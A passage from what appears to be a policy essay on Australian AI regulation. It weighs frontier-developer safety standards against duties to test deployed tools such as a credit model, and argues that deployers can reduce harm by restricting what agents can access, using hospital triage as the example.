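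The duty to notify the government would have made the clearest difference, because the report could have come several weeks earlier. So the duties would have improved the response, but they may well have failed to prevent the incident unless the regulator had already written something as specific as the gateway rule.

Australia's plans don't match this result. The government intends to write binding safety standards for frontier developers, whose compliance is weaker evidence of safety. It has announced no duty to test tools like the credit model, for which compliance would be good evidence. The automated-decision rules that start on 10 December will help a little, but Lander & Rogers describes them as mainly about transparency.

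It is reasonable to start with frontier companies, because their models could do far more damage than a credit-scoring system. A standard that removes a third of a very large risk may prevent more harm than one that removes nearly all of a small one. APRA and other existing regulators can also already deal with banks. These reasons support regulating frontier developers, but they don't show that an agent is safe because it passed a test. Ministers who present a passed test as proof of safety may encourage hospitals and departments to give agents more freedom than the evidence supports.

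Deployers can strengthen the argument by limiting what an agent can do. A hospital could use one only to sort appointment requests, give it no internet connection or access to medical records, and have staff confirm every urgent case. Most of the harms, such as a delayed appointment or a misread request, would then be easy to list, and the hospital could test for them on last year's requests. The underlying model would be just as unpredictable, but it would have far fewer ways to hurt anyone.
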